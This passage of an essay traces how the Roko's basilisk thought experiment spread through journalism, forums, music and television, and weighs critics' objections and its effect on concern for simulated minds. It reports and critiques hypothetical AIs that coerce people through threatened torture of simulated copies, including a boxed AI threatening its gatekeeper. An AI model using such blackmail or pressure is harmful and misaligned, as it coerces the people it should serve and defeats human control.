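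Journalists found the subject early. Nitasha Tiku wrote about New York's futurists for the news site Betabeat in July 2012, when, according to RationalWiki, people on LessWrong still avoided mentioning the basilisk openly. RationalWiki's editors call the basilisk "a reliable space-filler" for reporters with a LessWrong story to write. Charlie Stross's blog post in February 2013 brought it to science fiction readers. The editors add that even science fiction writers found it hard to believe the story wasn't made up.

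Corrections also circulated. In *Roko's Basilisk, or why we're all going to robot hell*, a thread on the forum of the gaming site Penny Arcade, one reader complained that the article under discussion was full of mistakes and pointed out that most people at LessWrong, including its leaders, didn't believe in the basilisk. The same reader answered Stross's objection that people today contribute only indirectly to a distant superintelligence by arguing that, if each generation of AI builds the next, somebody who brings the first one forward by a year brings all the later ones forward by the same amount.

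On 15 June 2014 the basilisk reached MetaFilter, a site where members post and discuss links. The opening post of the thread *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* was mostly RationalWiki's text with a joke warning added. Within half an hour, commenters had compared the AI to God, welcomed their new overlords and asked whether being a simulation of oneself was punishment enough already.

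The thread also shows how people added to the story. When one member said that a future copy of him would still not be him, another replied that he couldn't know he wasn't the copy, and presented this as LessWrong's argument. A third pasted in Stuart Armstrong's tale of Dave and the boxed AI, introducing it with "In other words". RationalWiki's editors say that Roko never used the idea that the reader might already be a simulation, but anyone who learned about the basilisk from this thread would have thought he did.

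### The Slate article

On 17 July 2014, David Auerbach published *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time* in the online magazine Slate. It gave the basilisk a much larger audience, and writers still borrow its headline.

Auerbach opens by warning, in mock horror, that reading on may commit you to an eternity of torment. He compares the basilisk to internet legends such as Slender Man, a faceless figure who stalks children, and to the cursed videotape in the horror film *The Ring*. In his telling, even death is no escape, because the AI will resurrect you and begin the torment again.

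He then explains the threat with Newcomb's problem. In his version the basilisk is the predictor, and the boxes hold a lifetime spent helping to build the AI and, possibly, eternal torment. To predict your choice, the AI would have to simulate you, so you may be inside its simulation as you decide. The comparison is a lively introduction, but it overstates the similarity. Newcomb's player is told that the predictor exists and how reliable she is, whereas Roko's reader has only Roko's guess about what a future AI might do.

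Auerbach turns serious in the last part, arguing that for Yudkowsky and many of his readers, the singularity amounts to the arrival of a machine God. He distrusts people who combine messianic ambitions with certainty and a lot of money. In a line that RationalWiki quotes, he says he worries less about the basilisk than about people "who believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality". So his target is a way of thinking in which large enough numbers can justify anything. Roko had objected to something similar when he called the punishment "oh-so-very utilitarian". Auerbach also repeats a quip that belief in the basilisk may be a "referendum on autism", which is an unfair insult and explains nothing.

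The article's subtitle describes techno-futurists as "so freaked out", but Auerbach doesn't establish how many of them were. Very few respondents to the 2016 survey were still worried.

Auerbach made an important change to the story by describing the AI as evil, or at least somewhat malevolent. Roko's was the friendly AI that SIAI hoped to build, and his complaint about CEV depended on that, since people would oppose building an evil AI anyway.

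The reports of distress grew as well. West Coast Stat Views quotes a passage from Auerbach's Slate article in which Yudkowsky says that Roko had given nightmares to "several LessWrong users" and brought them "to the point of breakdown". Auerbach seems to have combined the one person with nightmares in Roko's post with the unnamed readers in Yudkowsky's notice. Winey writes in *Roko Cuckoo!*, a newsletter post from June 2026, that Yudkowsky deleted the thread because users were having panic attacks. A photo gallery published the next month by the Croatian newspaper 24sata, *FOTO Uznemirujući misaoni eksperiment oko AI-ja*, adds insomnia and deep existential fear. Some readers may well have had these symptoms, but neither account identifies a witness.

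Slate's article prompted Yudkowsky to explain himself. Three days after it appeared, he made his remark about Cthulhu in a comment on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, and on 7 August he posted his long account on Reddit. Both came four years after the deletion, and probably far fewer people read them than read Slate's article.

### xkcd

On 21 November 2014, members of LessWrong discussed that day's *xkcd*, a webcomic popular with programmers. The comic was about an AI in a box, and it mentioned the basilisk only in the text that appears when a reader hovers over the picture. In that text, the cartoonist, Randall Munroe, says he is working on an AI that will eternally torment everyone who failed to make fun of the people who believe in the basilisk.

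Munroe's joke makes sense only to readers who already know the story, which suggests that the basilisk was widely known by then. The joke is also a version of the "many gods" objection, since Munroe's AI punishes the opposite behaviour and is no less plausible than Roko's.

Yudkowsky responded with a twelve-paragraph comment about RationalWiki, which nobody had brought up. A forum user, Alexander Wales, told him that anyone with a little knowledge of public relations could see this was a poor way to limit the damage. RationalWiki quotes Yudkowsky as joking in 2014 that future superintelligences simulate people who talk about the basilisk and condemn them to "an eternity of forum posts" about it.

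### Grimes, Musk and television

The Canadian musician Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk into her 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood". The name is a pun on rococo, the ornate style of eighteenth-century France. Grimes explained that an AI will torture the character for ever, "but she's also kind of like Marie Antoinette". In 2018 Elon Musk made the same pun, discovered that Grimes had already used it and wrote to her. She said he was the first person in three years to understand the joke. Roko had mentioned Musk in passing in the deleted post.

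When Elon Musk and Grimes began a relationship, newspapers had to explain the basilisk to readers of celebrity news. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* explains it through Newcomb's problem, as Auerbach had. But it describes the predictor as someone who knows the future, perhaps because she has a time machine. With a time machine, there is no puzzle, because the player's choice really would cause the money to be in the box.

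Later that year Grimes released "We Appreciate Power". According to its press release, if you listen to the song, future AI overlords will see that you have supported their message and be "less likely to delete your offspring". A few months earlier, the television comedy *Silicon Valley* had used the basilisk as a plot device. Gilfoyle, a cynical programmer, agrees to work on an AI because "our digital overlords will punish those of us who did not help". Neither the press release nor Gilfoyle's line is about simulated copies.

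Charlie Brooker's series *Black Mirror* refers to the basilisk in the 2025 episode "Plaything". A games reviewer becomes convinced that the small creatures in a 1990s computer game are alive, and he kills an acquaintance who has been torturing them for fun. Here a human tortures software, the reverse of Roko's story. Two earlier episodes are closer to the version with copies. In "White Christmas", from 2014, a technician breaks the will of a woman's digital copy so that it will run her household, and in "USS Callister" a man torments digital copies of his employees inside a game. RationalWiki lists both as similar to the basilisk without claiming that Brooker took the idea from it. Brooker could have found the idea elsewhere, such as in Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, which came out within months of Roko's post and describes a society that deters bad behaviour by torturing simulations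 of the dead.

### How the versions differ

By 2026 writers were using the basilisk in two ways. Winey and 24sata explain it at length, focusing mainly on the torture. Winey's post looks like a set of answers pasted from a chatbot, so it is a poor source on the events of 2010 but a reasonable sample of what someone asking a chatbot might learn. Others mention the basilisk briefly, as a sign of what people in the AI industry are like. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) introduces it as a favourite of "Tech-industry guys" before discussing their vision of the future. HeadTopics' *Basilisco de Roku*, in Spanish, treats it as a symbol of the beliefs of AI executives and confuses Roko with Roku, a brand of streaming device.

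The table compares how each version states the threat.

| Version | Who is punished | Is a copy tortured? | Is the AI benevolent? | Is this a wrong to the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RationalWiki (2021 copy) | People who knew and did too little | Yes | Yes | No, it matters only if you identify with the copy |
| MetaFilter, opening post (2014) | Anyone new to the idea | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slate (2014) | People who know and don't help | Yes, and you may be in a simulation already | No | No |
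| The Conversation (2018) | People who know and don't help | No | Not specified | No copy |
| Winey (2026) | People who know and don't work for it tirelessly | Yes | Yes | No, though the copy feels it |
| 24sata (2026) | People who know and don't do everything they can | Yes, and you may be in a simulation already | Yes | No |
| Defector (2026) | People who don't help, and their descendants | No | Not specified | No copy |
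| HeadTopics (2026) | People who know and don't help | No | Not specified | No copy |

Eight versions, not chosen at random, are too few to establish that the simulated copies are disappearing from the story, even if all eight fit that pattern. The copies appear in three versions that were circulating in 2014 and in only two of the four from 2026. But the three early versions are nearly the same, because the MetaFilter post repeats RationalWiki, and Auerbach was writing when RationalWiki was still the obvious place to look the story up. Munroe's joke, also from 2014, has no copies. Gilfoyle's 2018 version has none either, while *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* has a tortured clone in 2020.

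Whether a retelling mentions the simulations seems to depend more on its purpose than its date. A writer explaining the basilisk soon has to say how an AI can punish people who may have died long before it existed. Winey raises this question in a post and answers that the AI "doesn't need a time machine", because it can simulate you down to the last neuron. A writer who needs only a sentence about strange beliefs in Silicon Valley can just say that the AI will punish people. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* identifies at least four premises that are almost unknown outside LessWrong, too many to explain in a single sentence.

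Simulated copies are only one way the AI reaches its victims. In the passages people quote from Roko's post, the victims are still alive when the AI arrives. In After Dinner Conversation's *E64. "The Machine"*, a podcast episode about a short story based on the basilisk, the AI masters time travel and comes back for anyone who failed to help. The Last Word on Nothing, a science blog, mentions the future copy but also reports "noodling offshoots" in which the AI abducts you from your own past. In Defector's version the AI can punish people's descendants, and in Grimes's press release it might delete those descendants. A 2018 sourcebook for a role-playing game reverses the targets, with an AI that plans to torture its creators and spare the people who worked against it.

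Descriptions of the torture don't always mention copies either. In the opening summary of LessWrong's account, as reproduced on the Alignment Forum, the AI tortures "anyone who imagined the agent" but did nothing to bring it about. The summary doesn't specify whether the victim is a person or a simulation. Readers will probably imagine being tortured in person, unless they already know the popular version and imagine a copy instead.

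24sata's version is the most elaborate of the recent ones. Its AI is a benevolent saviour that nevertheless tortures your consciousness for ever in a simulation you can't tell from reality, and you can't be sure you aren't in one now. Armstrong's argument, which a MetaFilter user had quoted as another way of stating the basilisk, has thus become part of the story. 24sata also calls the threat real because it is "logically inevitable", whereas Roko wrote only of an "ominous possibility".

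None of the eight statements of the threat presents the torture as an injury to anyone but the reader. Winey's post comes closest by noting that the pain "feels completely real" to the simulated you, but it does so to frighten the reader. Concern for the simulated people themselves appears only in the comments on MetaFilter, where a member quoted a passage from another Banks novel, *The Hydrogen Sonata*, about people who simulate whole populations in order to predict them. In the passage, once the simulated individuals can hope and suffer, switching off the program amounts to genocide. Fifteen members marked that comment as a favourite, the same number as for a comment asking who "gives a fig" if an AI tortures a future copy.

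### Why a forbidden idea spreads

The usual explanation for the basilisk's fame is the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people look at it. The name comes from Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 to have an aerial photograph of her house taken off a website. Hardly anybody had downloaded the picture before the lawsuit, but hundreds of thousands of people visited the site in the following month.

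RationalWiki and LessWrong agree on very little about the basilisk, but both say that the ban spread it. LessWrong's own page says the ban "had the opposite of its intended effect". Other posts on the forum offer a rough comparison. RationalWiki's editors say that members had often posted silly extensions of the forum's ideas, and that readers voted almost all of them down and forgot them. Armstrong's post about Dave is a better comparison, because it appeared on the same forum in the same year and its threat is at least as cruel, but Yudkowsky didn't ban it. People who follow these subjects know the post, but it hasn't become famous outside that group as the basilisk has.

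The comparison isn't perfect, because the posts differed in other ways. Armstrong's AI threatens a fictional man called Dave, while Roko's threatens whoever is reading. Searches also didn't rise until late 2012. If the deletion itself had attracted people, searches should have risen in 2010, just as visits to the website with Streisand's house rose within weeks. The ban seems to have spread the story slowly, by giving outside writers a reason to tell it whenever they mentioned LessWrong.

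One of them, writing in The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux*, quotes Yudkowsky's notice about psychological damage, asks whether her readers are intrigued, and admits that she is too. She then sets out to understand the idea he had tried to erase. The ban kept attracting people after it was lifted, because "banned" is still a good word to put in a headline. *Roko's basilisk*, on the popular science site IFLScience, still introduces the idea as one that you might regret reading about and that a forum "briefly banned", although the ban lasted five years.

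The second explanation is that the basilisk resembles a chain letter, which promises bad luck to anyone who reads it and doesn't pass it on. Internet horror stories have adopted the same device. In one, a doctored photograph of a grinning dog haunts the dreams of people who see it until they show it to somebody else. When Stross posted about the basilisk in 2013, a reader called Jay Rishel compared it to the Game, a long-running prank whose only rule is that you lose whenever you remember you are playing. Rishel complained that Stross had made everyone lose, and said he had retweeted the link "so all my friends lost too". The anthropologist Beth Singler also lists a page about the Game among the sources for *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*.

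The story in After Dinner Conversation presents the basilisk as a letter in which the narrator explains the threat to a friend, asks for $3,000 and warns that the AI might one day punish a refusal. One of the podcast's three hosts said he would pay. The hosts also asked whether it was ethical to send the letter, since the friend could have pleaded ignorance until it arrived. They guessed that if you sent a thousand such letters asking for $100, "more than a few" people would send the money.

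A chain letter spreads because it threatens people who keep it to themselves, but Roko's AI punishes people who don't give enough. Telling a friend does nothing to protect you and may put the friend in danger. Someone who believed in the basilisk and cared about her friends would therefore say nothing about it, much as Yudkowsky wanted. The people who do pass it on mostly find it funny or have an article to write. This fits the retellings, in which the warning to the reader is nearly always a joke or a hook.

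The chain-letter explanation rests almost entirely on this likeness in form and a few remarks like Rishel's. Nobody seems to have asked many people why they shared the story, and the 2016 survey was about worrying, not sharing. The two explanations may also depend on each other, because people who retell the basilisk can quote a real notice, from an expert on the subject, about damage to real readers, while chain-letter writers have to invent the man who ignored the warning and died.

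## What do critics object to, and what do they mock?

Some critics of the basilisk think the blackmail could never work, and others don't believe that a copy of you would be you. Many object mainly to the people who took the idea seriously. Few dwell on another possible objection, that simulated beings can't suffer.

Some of the jokes also contain arguments. RationalWiki's editors quote a line from Greg Egan's story "Crystal Nights", in which the modern version of Pascal's wager is "sucking up to as many Transhumanists as possible" in case one of them turns into God. Egan is mocking transhumanists, but he also has a point, because someone who has to flatter every possible god doesn't know which one to obey. On LessWrong, one reader joked about building a paperclip-making AI out of spite unless the future AI went far out of its way to be pleasing. The joke relies on the idea that people can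 presumably threaten an AI before they build it, if it can threaten them before it exists.

### Religion in disguise

RationalWiki's article suggests that readers mentally replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". The substitution works surprisingly well, since the AI knows what people thought about it, judges them after they die and sends some of them to hell. The article describes MIRI's purpose in the same way, as making a "friendly local god" happen before a bad one does.

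Beth Singler studied the resemblance in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, published in 2017 in a special issue of the journal *Implicit Religion* that she edited. Scholars use the term "implicit religion" for religious patterns in activities that people regard as secular. Singler mostly cites public writing on the web, including RationalWiki's copy of Roko's post, LessWrong's own page, the Slate article and six items by Yudkowsky. She also cites two threads from a Reddit forum devoted to the basilisk, where people were posting their own refutations in 2015.

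Singler announced her research in *Don't Read This Post* (2016), writing that she would "not debate the logic, or validity" of the thought experiment. As a social anthropologist, she asked how people on forums like LessWrong distinguish their own reasoning from religion. She concluded that expecting the Singularity to be a being with its own intentions can count as implicit religion. The people who expect it are openly atheist, deride religion and contrast it with their own rationality, yet they return to religious stories.

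Singler is therefore criticizing how these people see themselves. Her conclusion cannot show that the blackmail fails, because an idea can resemble a religious one and still be true.

Singler's material is better suited to studying the public story than what LessWrong members believed. She calls the AI "hypothetical, but inevitable" in her announcement, and the same odd phrase appears in RationalWiki's article. Roko was less certain, writing "if a positive singularity does occur". Singler reports that people often call the AI itself "the Singularity", whereas Roko used that word for the event and called the AI a singleton. An inevitable AI with a capitalized name sounds more like a god than the one in Roko's post. People who retold the story may have added some of its religious tone, although the phrase "living hell" is Roko's own.

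Journalists took up Singler's idea with less restraint. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, Sally Adee quotes her and asks whether the basilisk is just "Pascal's Wager for the Soylent set" (Soylent is a meal-replacement drink popular with programmers). Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence* adapts the title of Jonathan Edwards's 1741 sermon. It also mentions some transhumanists' hope that a future computer simulation will bring everybody back to life as immortals. That hope, like the fear of the basilisk, assumes that a simulated copy of a person is that person, so someone who expects to live for ever as a copy can't dismiss the basilisk by saying that the copy would be somebody else.

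West Coast Stat Views says the story is about a vengeful God casting you into hell, "nothing more, nothing less". But the basilisk will exist only if people build it, whereas God's existence doesn't depend on what believers do. Roko's answer was to build something else, and Pascal had no equivalent option.

According to RationalWiki, Charlie Stross objected that people today have too indirect a part in creating the AI to deserve punishment. He was attacking the logic of the threat, and his comparison of these people to Hitler's great-great-grandmother is a good reply to an AI that acts as a judge.

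This objection is less effective against an AI that punishes people as a deterrent. A kidnapper can threaten a family who have done nothing wrong, as long as they have money. Roko's AI likewise needs people to be able to help it. The gaming-forum reader who answered Stross doubted that most people could, and thought ordinary donations would have little effect on when the AI arrives because progress depends on a few people having the right ideas.

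RationalWiki's editors also argue that the AI could face the same threat. It could never be sure that it wasn't in a simulation itself, run by a more powerful AI to see how it treated the simulated people in its care. If it tortured them, it might be tortured too. The editors think it would be more logical for the AI to conclude that it *is* being tested. That goes too far, because a more powerful AI might just as well reward cruelty. The editors add that the whole idea could "just be really silly".

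### Clever people and a frightening idea

Critics often say that LessWrong's members wanted to be more rational than everybody else and reasoned their way into fearing a monster that nobody else would have worried about. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar charge when he called superintelligence "the idea that eats smart people" in the title of a talk, which members of MetaFilter discussed in December 2016. Two years earlier, the blogger Chris Hallquist had titled a post "Roko's Basilisk illustrates the problems with the LessWrong community".

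RationalWiki's editors offer the best explanation of how this could happen. Extra details make a story less probable but more vivid, and so easier to believe. Once people have imagined it, they are reluctant to treat its probability as negligible. Suppose a reader thinks of 200 AIs, at most one of which could ever come to power, and gives each a 1% chance because she doesn't dare go lower. Her probabilities add up to 200%, so on average they must be at least double what they should be. The editors conclude that the more convincing a story is, the less likely it is. This is too strong, because good evidence can also make a story convincing.

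Critics got much of their case against the basilisk from Yudkowsky, who had written about the danger of detailed stories and the mistake of singling out one hypothesis for no good reason. LessWrong's members therefore had the arguments to dismiss the basilisk before Roko posted it. A sympathetic critic would conclude that they didn't need rescuing from their own ideas, while a hostile one would ask why those arguments didn't help the people who were frightened.

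RationalWiki's editors also think the forum's morality made the story believable. Yudkowsky had argued that it would be right to torture one person for 50 years if this kept dust specks out of enough people's eyes. The editors contrast this with Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a happy city that depends on the torture of one child, which most readers don't see as their ideal society. A community that accepts the dust-speck argument might well expect a friendly AI to torture a few donors for the general good. But Yudkowsky himself accepted the argument and did not expect a friendly AI to do this.

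Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied to the critics in October 2015, when LessWrong lifted its ban. He pointed out that anybody with a few points from other users could post on LessWrong, so Roko's post didn't mean that other people there agreed with it. Commenters had promptly rejected Roko's argument, both as a reason to oppose work on AI safety and as a reason to support it. Bensinger put much of the blame for the myth on the forum's moderators. For years their ban had kept members from explaining what they thought, and outsiders took it as a sign that members were terrified.

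He also traced how the accusation about fundraising spread. RationalWiki had described the basilisk as an argument that people used to get donations, other sites repeated this, and Business Insider finally told its readers that they had better help the robots. Bensinger thought it was much worse to accuse a man of using a bad argument to extort money than to say that he owns a blog where somebody once posted one. Five months after his correction, Singler still reported that some members dismissed the basilisk as an attempt to encourage donations to MIRI.

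Bensinger had an interest in defending his employer's reputation, but other evidence supports his main point. LessWrong's own page says that members "broadly rejected" the argument, and only about one in twenty respondents to the 2016 survey called it correct. In *Todays xkcd*, the forum's November 2014 discussion of Randall Munroe's comic, members joked that they had been "rokorolled". One of them suggested publishing a page about what "we, you know, actually think", and LessWrong did so almost a year later.

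His reply doesn't fully answer the charge that the idea frightened people, because someone can reject an argument and still be afraid of it. RationalWiki's editors say this happened to some readers. Most members probably didn't believe the argument, and it probably did badly upset a few of them. Many disputes about the episode consist of one side repeating the first claim and the other repeating the second.

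Some critics explained the fear by insulting the people who felt it. After David Auerbach's Slate article repeated the quip about autism, a LessWrong member wrote that the person most upset had seemed to her prone to anxiety and obsession, not autistic. This is only one person's impression, but it fits the survey's finding about obsessive-compulsive disorder. Andrew Hickey, a former participant in the forum, treated the subject more kindly in *The Basilisk Murders*, a detective novel set at a convention of the "Safe Singularity Foundation".

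Bensinger also complained that articles mocking the basilisk can leave readers who have never heard of decision theory thinking that only hobbyists discuss it, though academics disagree about problems in the field such as Newcomb's. He compared this to making fun of string theory to people who have never heard of it.

### Power

Elizabeth Sandifer connected the basilisk with the far right in her book *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (2017). Nicoll (2018) writes in *Let The Ants Try* that the book begins with three men: Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Land and the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who also writes as Mencius Moldbug. Land and Yarvin are the best-known neoreactionaries. Nicoll thinks each of the three, in his own way, supplied the philosophy behind present-day bigotry.

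Sandifer makes a narrower claim in Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, where she says her book no more implies that Yudkowsky is a neoreactionary than that Yarvin is a socialist. But she concedes that she was insinuating something by putting "neoreaction" and "basilisk" together in the title.

A reader on The StoryGraph thought she was treating the basilisk as "the secret flaw in AI alignment thinking" (alignment is the effort to make AI pursue the right goals). That would be a serious criticism, because it would mean that Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had reasoned carefully about friendly AI, somebody had followed his reasoning to a horrible conclusion, and he could only forbid people to mention it. The reader answers that the idea wasn't Yudkowsky's and that he banned it for a different reason. The second point matches Yudkowsky's own account. The first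 is weaker, because Roko built his threat out of Yudkowsky's decision theory and CEV.

In Eruditorum Press' *Basilisk a Reaction*, Sandifer lists several hostile reviews of her book, one in about ten parts, and says another critic had "entirely sensible and justifiable reasons" for disliking it.

There are few known links between the basilisk and neoreaction. Michael Anissimov told neoreactionaries to take the idea seriously, but Nick Land treated the affair as entertainment. He called Yudkowsky's angry comment "among the most gloriously gone texts of modern times", as quoted on RationalWiki. In 2014 he published a horror novella about a technological cult that resembles LessWrong.

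Sandifer's subject looked more important a few years later. Current Affairs' *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries* (2022) introduced an interview with her by pointing to two Republican candidates, Blake Masters and the future vice-president J. D. Vance, who had close ties to Yarvin and to the investor Peter Thiel. World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko’s basilisk* (2025) tries to explain why Thiel warns of a coming doomsday while apparently working for both sides, and offers the basilisk as "the only thing that comes to mind." This is a guess about Thiel's private beliefs, though the essay's title states it as fact.

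Carl Brown, a critic of the AI industry whom West Coast Stat Views quotes at length, grants that there are many versions of the basilisk and that some people who fear AI say they believe none of them. He still thinks the story shows what powers rationalists expect a superintelligence to have. Perhaps it does, but the usual case for worrying about AI depends on much weaker powers. An AI could turn people into paperclips without rebuilding the dead or influencing anybody in its past.

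Albert Burneko wrote the most forceful political criticism for Defector in September 2026. Two engineers at the AI company Anthropic had said publicly that AI might kill everybody, and one of them put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. The other had quit his job. Burneko observed that nearly everyone else in the industry who makes such predictions goes on building AI. He thinks they want the public to stop asking whether anybody should build it and to ask only how. He suspects them of marketing, or of enjoying the thought that humanity's fate depends on their work. (RationalWiki's editors had been similarly suspicious of MIRI, which they say asked LessWrong's readers in 2014 for frightening stories about AI takeover to use in its marketing.)

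Burneko argues that the basilisk relies on the same trick. Its premise is a future that nobody can prevent, and its conclusion is that people should adapt to that future now. He calls this an "enticement to abandon the concept of human intention altogether", and also calls it evil and fascist.

Besides insults, critics offer a good argument. Someone who helps the AI out of fear is treating its arrival as outside human control, but it depends on what people decide. If everybody refused to build the AI, it wouldn't exist to punish them. The threat works only on someone who expects enough *other* people to help, and each person who gives in makes that expectation more reasonable for the next.

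An engineer could answer that one company's refusal wouldn't stop its competitors, so careful people may as well do the work. This assumes that somebody will build the AI whatever happens, which Burneko disputes. The engineer could still be right, because one person can't refuse for everybody else. Burneko argues that people could make the decision together. That would take laws or agreements.

Burneko's reading fits the popular version of the story much better than the original. Roko had considered the same future and concluded that people should refuse to build that kind of AI, which is the sort of decision Burneko wants them to make. Yudkowsky is an awkward example too, since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, argues for stopping the development of superhuman AI. Burneko's other claim, that present AI is too feeble to be dangerous, is his weakest. He compares it to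 autocorrect, which is a poor description of systems that were writing and running software in 2026. His argument about inevitability doesn't depend on that claim, since people could also decide together not to build something dangerous.

### Which part of the story each critic rejects

| Critic | Main target | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| RationalWiki | The idea that a copy is you, and the blackmail logic | "you do not feel the torture of the simulated you" |
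| Stross | The blackmail logic | "like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother" |
| Singler | The people, as believers in something like a religion | "how implicitly religious thought experiments can be" |
| West Coast Stat Views | The idea that a copy is you, and the people | "has your name shouldn't be that big of a deal" |
| Brown | The people, for the powers they attribute to AI | "what kind of crazy underlies all this SuperAI nonsense" |
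| Sandifer | The people and their philosophy | "Obviously I'm insinuating something" |
| World of Weird Things | One person, Thiel | "what in the hell Thiel is talking about" |
| Burneko | The people who build AI | "They want it to be accepted as inevitable" |

None of these critics mainly argues that simulated beings can't suffer. RationalWiki's editors call it "not unduly strange" to think that a mind could run on a different machine, but leave open whether anybody could do it. West Coast Stat Views describes sentient characters in a simulation as "potentially an unsettling thought". Burneko comes closest to a denial when he mocks the hope that a big enough vocabulary database will "transubstantiate into a mind", as bread becomes the body of Christ in Catholic doctrine. But he is talking about language models, which are a different kind of program from a simulation of a particular person's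 brain.

RationalWiki's editors compare the imagined copies to voodoo dolls, which can hurt only people who believe in them. The comparison fits the fear, and it fits copies that exist only in someone's imagination. But if an AI ever ran the simulation, a simulated person, unlike a doll, might feel pain whether or not anyone had believed in the threat.

A poster on a gaming forum argued against the blackmail by pointing to the copy's pain. If the copy is somebody else, the AI is threatening to torture other people unless you help it. But it wants your help to reduce suffering, so it is threatening to cause more of what it wants to prevent. Another poster had given the utilitarian answer, that the torture does less harm than an earlier singularity prevents. An AI that reasoned this way would have to count the harm to every copy it tortured.

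## Did it change how outsiders see concern for simulated suffering?

Most jokes about the basilisk are about the people who feared it. But someone who thinks that computer programs might one day suffer, and wants to prevent this, could reasonably worry that the laughter reached them as well. The episode could have affected public opinion in at least three ways:

- Ridicule spilled over onto all concern for simulated minds. If so, people who know the story should be less willing to protect such minds than similar people who don't know it, and writers who dismiss the concern should sometimes cite the basilisk.
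- Ridicule stayed on the blackmail, the ban and LessWrong. In that case, knowing the story should make little difference to what people think about simulated minds.
- The story introduced people to the idea that a copy could suffer. People who know it should then be more willing to protect simulated minds, and some of them should say that the basilisk first interested them in the subject.

No study seems to have measured whether the story changed how outsiders see concern for simulated suffering. Even a good survey could mislead, because opposite effects cancel out. Suppose 100 people hear the story, and ten come to take simulated suffering less seriously while another ten take it more seriously by the same amount. The average would be the same as if the ridicule had never spread beyond LessWrong, even though the story changed the minds of 20 people.

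### What outsiders wrote

None of the best-known critics cites the basilisk as a reason to think that simulated beings don't matter, which would be the clearest sign of spillover. Albert Burneko comes closest in his September 2026 essay for Defector. He writes that there are "plenty of good reasons to unplug Claude", Anthropic's chatbot, as though switching it off could harm nobody. But this comes from his view that Claude is a glorified autocorrect, not from the basilisk.

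Burneko uses the basilisk against a different belief, that AI might kill everybody. He introduces the story as popular with "the most exhausting humans who ever lived", and parodies the engineers' estimates by announcing a two per cent chance that blogs will bring the planets into alignment. He connects the basilisk to the engineers with an argument about treating the future as inevitable, but much of his mockery relies on association. Rob Bensinger had complained in 2015 about similar damage to decision theory. If ridicule of the basilisk can spread to extinction warnings and decision theory, it could presumably spread to concern for simulated minds too.

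The June 2014 MetaFilter thread *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* better shows how ordinary outsiders reacted, because many of the commenters had only just heard the story. They were mostly scornful of LessWrong. Of the comments posted in the first 45 minutes, the one with the most favourites (61) said that LessWrong's members were as rational as Scientologists are scientific. Another, with 30 favourites, said that these people sounded like "nuts" if they were changing their lives over the problem. One MetaFilter member had thought of LessWrong as an unremarkable place to talk about errors in reasoning, and was astonished by the story. That is direct evidence of a damaged reputation, though only from one person.

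Hardly anybody in those 45 minutes questioned whether a simulation could feel. A user called Jonathan Livengood came closest. He had "a good chuckle" at RationalWiki's claim that it is uncontroversial to think a mind could run on another machine. He also asked which theory of personal identity the argument relied on, and doubted that an AI could simulate people who had died long before. These are ordinary philosophical objections that apply to any story with copied minds.

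MartinWisse, the member who asked who "gives a fig" about a tortured copy, posted again two minutes later. He said he found it "far more worrying" that, as in Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, computers that can keep people alive after death can also run a virtual hell. So suffering inside computers did worry him, but the victim he described was "you", a person who had moved into the machine to go on living. He seems to have dismissed the basilisk because he thought the copy would be somebody else, whereas he could imagine ending up in Banks's hell himself.

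The thread also gives some reason to doubt that the basilisk taught people that a copy could suffer. Within 35 minutes of the opening post, members had mentioned Greg Egan, Harlan Ellison's torturing computer, two novels by Banks and the *Star Trek* Mirror Universe. They already knew about artificial and copied minds from fiction, and the Banks passage that one of them quoted shows far more sympathy for simulated people than Roko's post does. MetaFilter's members may read more science fiction than most people. The idea could have been new to people who read about the basilisk in celebrity news, but at least one such article, The Conversation's piece on Grimes and Elon Musk, didn't mention the copies.

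Academics have mostly discussed the basilisk as a feature of LessWrong. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) mentions it as an example of the "implicitly religious thought experiments" that scholars have studied on the forum. A reader who learned of the basilisk there would form an opinion about the community, but not necessarily about digital minds.

Testimony from people who study digital minds would be more useful. There doesn't seem to be a well-known case of a researcher blaming the basilisk for lost credibility or crediting it with starting their interest in the subject. But a researcher who wanted to avoid the association would have good reason to keep quiet, since complaining in public would renew it. Someone who stayed out of the field because it sounded too much like LessWrong probably wouldn't have written about it.

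Press coverage could provide another test. Someone could count how many articles about AI welfare from 2025 and 2026 mention the basilisk, and check whether the writers use it to dismiss the subject. No such count seems to exist, and a low number would be hard to interpret, because a journalist who leaves the basilisk out may think it irrelevant or may never have heard of it.

### Weirdness points

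Some respondents to the 2016 LessWrong survey thought that ideas like the basilisk made everybody involved look foolish. Peter Hurford, who writes about effective altruism (trying to do as much good as possible with one's time and money), proposed a simple explanation of how such embarrassment could spread from one idea to another.

Hurford argued that people have a limited number of "weirdness points" to spend, because each strange opinion makes listeners less willing to consider the next. He gave the example of trying to persuade all your friends to donate half their income to MIRI, become vegan, sign up to have their bodies frozen after death and demand open borders. He thought you would do better to push one of these ideas and be normal in other ways, including how you dress. Social psychologists had already described a similar idea, called "idiosyncrasy credits". Hurford admitted that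 his evidence was not very strong.

On this account, concern for simulated people was a strange idea to outsiders even before Roko posted, because it requires them to accept that a computer could hold a mind and that people would owe that mind something. If a listener hears this from a forum she connects with blackmail from the future, the forum has already used up her tolerance for strange ideas. Hurford suggested that effective altruists might keep their causes further apart, for example by leaving AI risk to MIRI. By the same reasoning, people who worry about digital suffering should keep their distance from LessWrong.

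The metaphor doesn't quite fit the basilisk, though, because Hurford was writing about opinions that people hold and can keep to themselves. Most LessWrong members lost points for a belief they didn't hold, and the ban kept them from saying so on their own forum.

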